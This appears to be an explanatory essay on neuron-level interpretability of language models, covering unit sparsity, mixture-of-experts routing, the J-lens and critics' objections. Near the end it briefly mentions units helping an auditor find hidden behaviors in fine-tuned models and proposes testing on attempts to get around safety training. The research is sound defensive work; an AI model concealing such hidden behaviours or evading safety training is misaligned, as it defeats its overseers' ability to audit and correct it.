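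The number of active units matters to anyone who wants to explain a whole prediction by reading units. If Cammarata's figures held in the largest Gemma 3 model, and the 2% to 4% of poles he doesn't understand were as active as the others, about 5,700 to 11,400 of the 286,000 units active on each token would have no explanation. A person would still have to work out how the other 275,000 or so combine.

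A narrower question needs far fewer units. The circuit for subject-verb agreement that Arora and colleagues found in Llama had on the order of 100 units, because it only had to account for the choice between two verbs. The reply credits that work with showing that circuits of units can be small and faithful. A small circuit may be enough for a safety researcher who wants to know why a model refused a request, but not for one who wants assurance that nothing else is going on.

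### The shared expert and the router

Two features of mixture-of-experts models complicate Goodfire's figure. One is the shared expert, a set of units that runs on every token regardless of the router. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched and did not count it in the 7.8% of units they kept. Counting it raises the share to about 18%, according to inneratom-ai. That fits a shared expert with about 512 units, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is 18%.

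Under that rule, all of the shared expert's units stay active, including the weak ones. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and routed units together, 12% of them, or about 550 per layer, were enough to stay within the same budget. This is the fairer number to compare with the dense models. It is still well below the largest Gemma's 21.5%, but the percentage leaves out the experts that the router did not choose, so the router has already done some of the selecting before the cutoff.

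The router also affects how selective a unit appears. In the 23-model study, a unit counted as selective if its strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. An expert processes only the tokens the router sends it. If it receives mostly punctuation, its units' strongest activations will fall on a few punctuation marks, even if the units would have responded to many other words.

To separate the two effects, inneratom-ai took the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models and grouped them with k-means instead of the router. K-means is a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into clusters of similar ones. The units looked almost as selective within these clusters as within the router's groups. Much of their apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand.

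The group had not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and they say the result might not carry over. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed, so the router does less of this kind of sorting. Cammarata also reports roughly similar findings for dense and mixture-of-experts models. His 90% estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, which is dense and has no router, so routing can't explain it. However, the most precise published measurements of sparsity and description quality come from a single model, where routing could contribute to the results.

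### Reading the output instead of the trigger

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) accept that many units fire on unrelated inputs, but ask what each unit contributes when it fires. If a unit always writes the same kind of thing, it could be readable even though its triggers seem unrelated.

To read a value vector, they use the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the underlying measurement as nudging the residual stream at one layer and recording how the final layer moves. The average response over many texts gives a matrix J for that layer. With E as the output embedding, the token scores for a value vector v are

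scores = E J v

Geva and colleagues multiplied v by E directly, which implicitly assumes that later layers pass the vector on unchanged. Suppose the output embedding has (1, 0) for "oven" and (0, 1) for "John", and a unit's value vector is (1, 0). Direct multiplication gives "oven" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. If later layers typically turn an added (1, 0) into a change of (0.2, 0.9) at the top of the model, the J-lens gives "oven" a score of 0.2 and "John" a score of 0.9. Because J is an average, it can still be wrong about the effect on a particular text.

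With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure measures how often a single activation writes a mixture, not how many kinds of text can activate the unit. A unit that wrote one concept with positive coefficients and an unrelated one with negative coefficients would therefore pass the test every time.

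The result does bear on the problem of one mixed value, as in a unit that promotes both "oven" and "court". Such units had seemed likely because Avrahamy and colleagues found several channels in value vectors. If Shone and Dunlap are right, either the channels within a value vector are usually related, or a typical activation has a noticeable effect through only one of them.

They also moved units' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Geva and colleagues had guessed that value vectors in the lower layers were hard to read because those layers use a different set of directions. That explanation is less plausible if the directions stay much the same through most of a model. But the bottom layers could be exceptions, and a set of directions can be stable from layer to layer without matching the output embedding.

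### The "John" unit

The clearest example in their study is unit 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit is clearly tangled if judged by its inputs, since password software and the New Testament are unrelated, but it has a single function if judged by its output.

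An existing automated description of when the unit activates doesn't mention "John". This is easy to understand if the description is based on the texts that activate the unit, since what those texts share is the next word.

Whenever the unit's gate is open, its up value is negative, so the unit subtracts its value vector. That vector points away from "John", so subtracting it raises the score of "John". For example, a gate value of 3 and an up value of −4 give a coefficient of −11.4. If the value vector lowers the score by 1 for each unit of coefficient, this coefficient raises it by 11.4.

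Positive coefficients can occur only when the gate is closed. A gate value of −1 with the same up value gives a coefficient of 1.1, which slightly lowers the score of "John". Collecting the texts with the highest coefficients, as Geva and colleagues did, would therefore turn up the unit's leaks. The leaks had the clearest pattern in the "again" unit, but in this one the strong negative coefficients do, although their sign is only a convention.

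On a literal memory reading, a unit stores an association between a pattern and a continuation, so the link from password crackers to "John" and the link from the Gospel to "John" would be separate memories. But the unit holds one value that several patterns can reach, so it resembles an entry in an index of answers more than a record of a fact.

Facts seem to depend on many such entries. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong, but those units generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed across units but still readable. If several units each make "John" more likely through a different concept, the model can still produce the answer when one is removed. This supports treating units as readable parts, but counts against the idea that each one holds a complete fact.

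### The sceptics

Cammarata's essay attracted extravagant praise but also doubts, some of which MIT Technology Review collected and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and did not think it made the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. A headline in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) attributes a sharper objection to Nanda, that Cammarata had stretched the word "readable" too far.

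Potts's assessment of the evidence for language models was fair in October. Cammarata himself called the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure came from preliminary audits. After the November papers, "hunch" is too harsh, because Tigges and colleagues tested whether their descriptions could predict and reproduce a unit's activity.

There is now some evidence from practical tasks on whether readable units make anything easier. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected units by what triggers them and what they write, with no additional training. These units were mostly better than keyword or similarity searches at detecting harmful text, but they tended to do worse than classifiers trained on labeled data. Adding their value vectors to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods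 did. The units also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. These results are useful, but other methods already do most of these things at least as well.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory behind safe AI, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top-tier models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different achievements. Knowing that a unit responds to the Titanic does not explain how the model uses thousands of such signals to produce text about a shipwreck. Neither Hilton's number nor any large percentage on the other side can be checked without a definition of understanding.

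Cammarata acknowledges that some readers took his claims too far. He says the finding has limits and is not a full solution, and he leaves open how much combinations of units matter. Shafran and colleagues found that days of the week share units in GPT-2 Large, which suggests that combinations matter a good deal, at least in some cases.

Another objection concerns the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's results but asks which documents they came from. Researchers study models' internals largely to anticipate surprising behavior, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail where they need it most. The user suggests testing cases including strings of nonsense, rare tokens that make models behave oddly, system prompts and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The user also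 proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt alone does.

One of its suggestions is to give a model a sequence generated by random rules, which the model must infer from the prompt to predict the next item. This would be an especially informative test of the memory reading, because no unit can have stored those rules during training. If descriptions of single units still predicted what the model did, the units would have to be doing something more general than recalling stored patterns. If the descriptions failed, they might still be accurate for text that resembles the training data, and the 90% figure would need that qualification.
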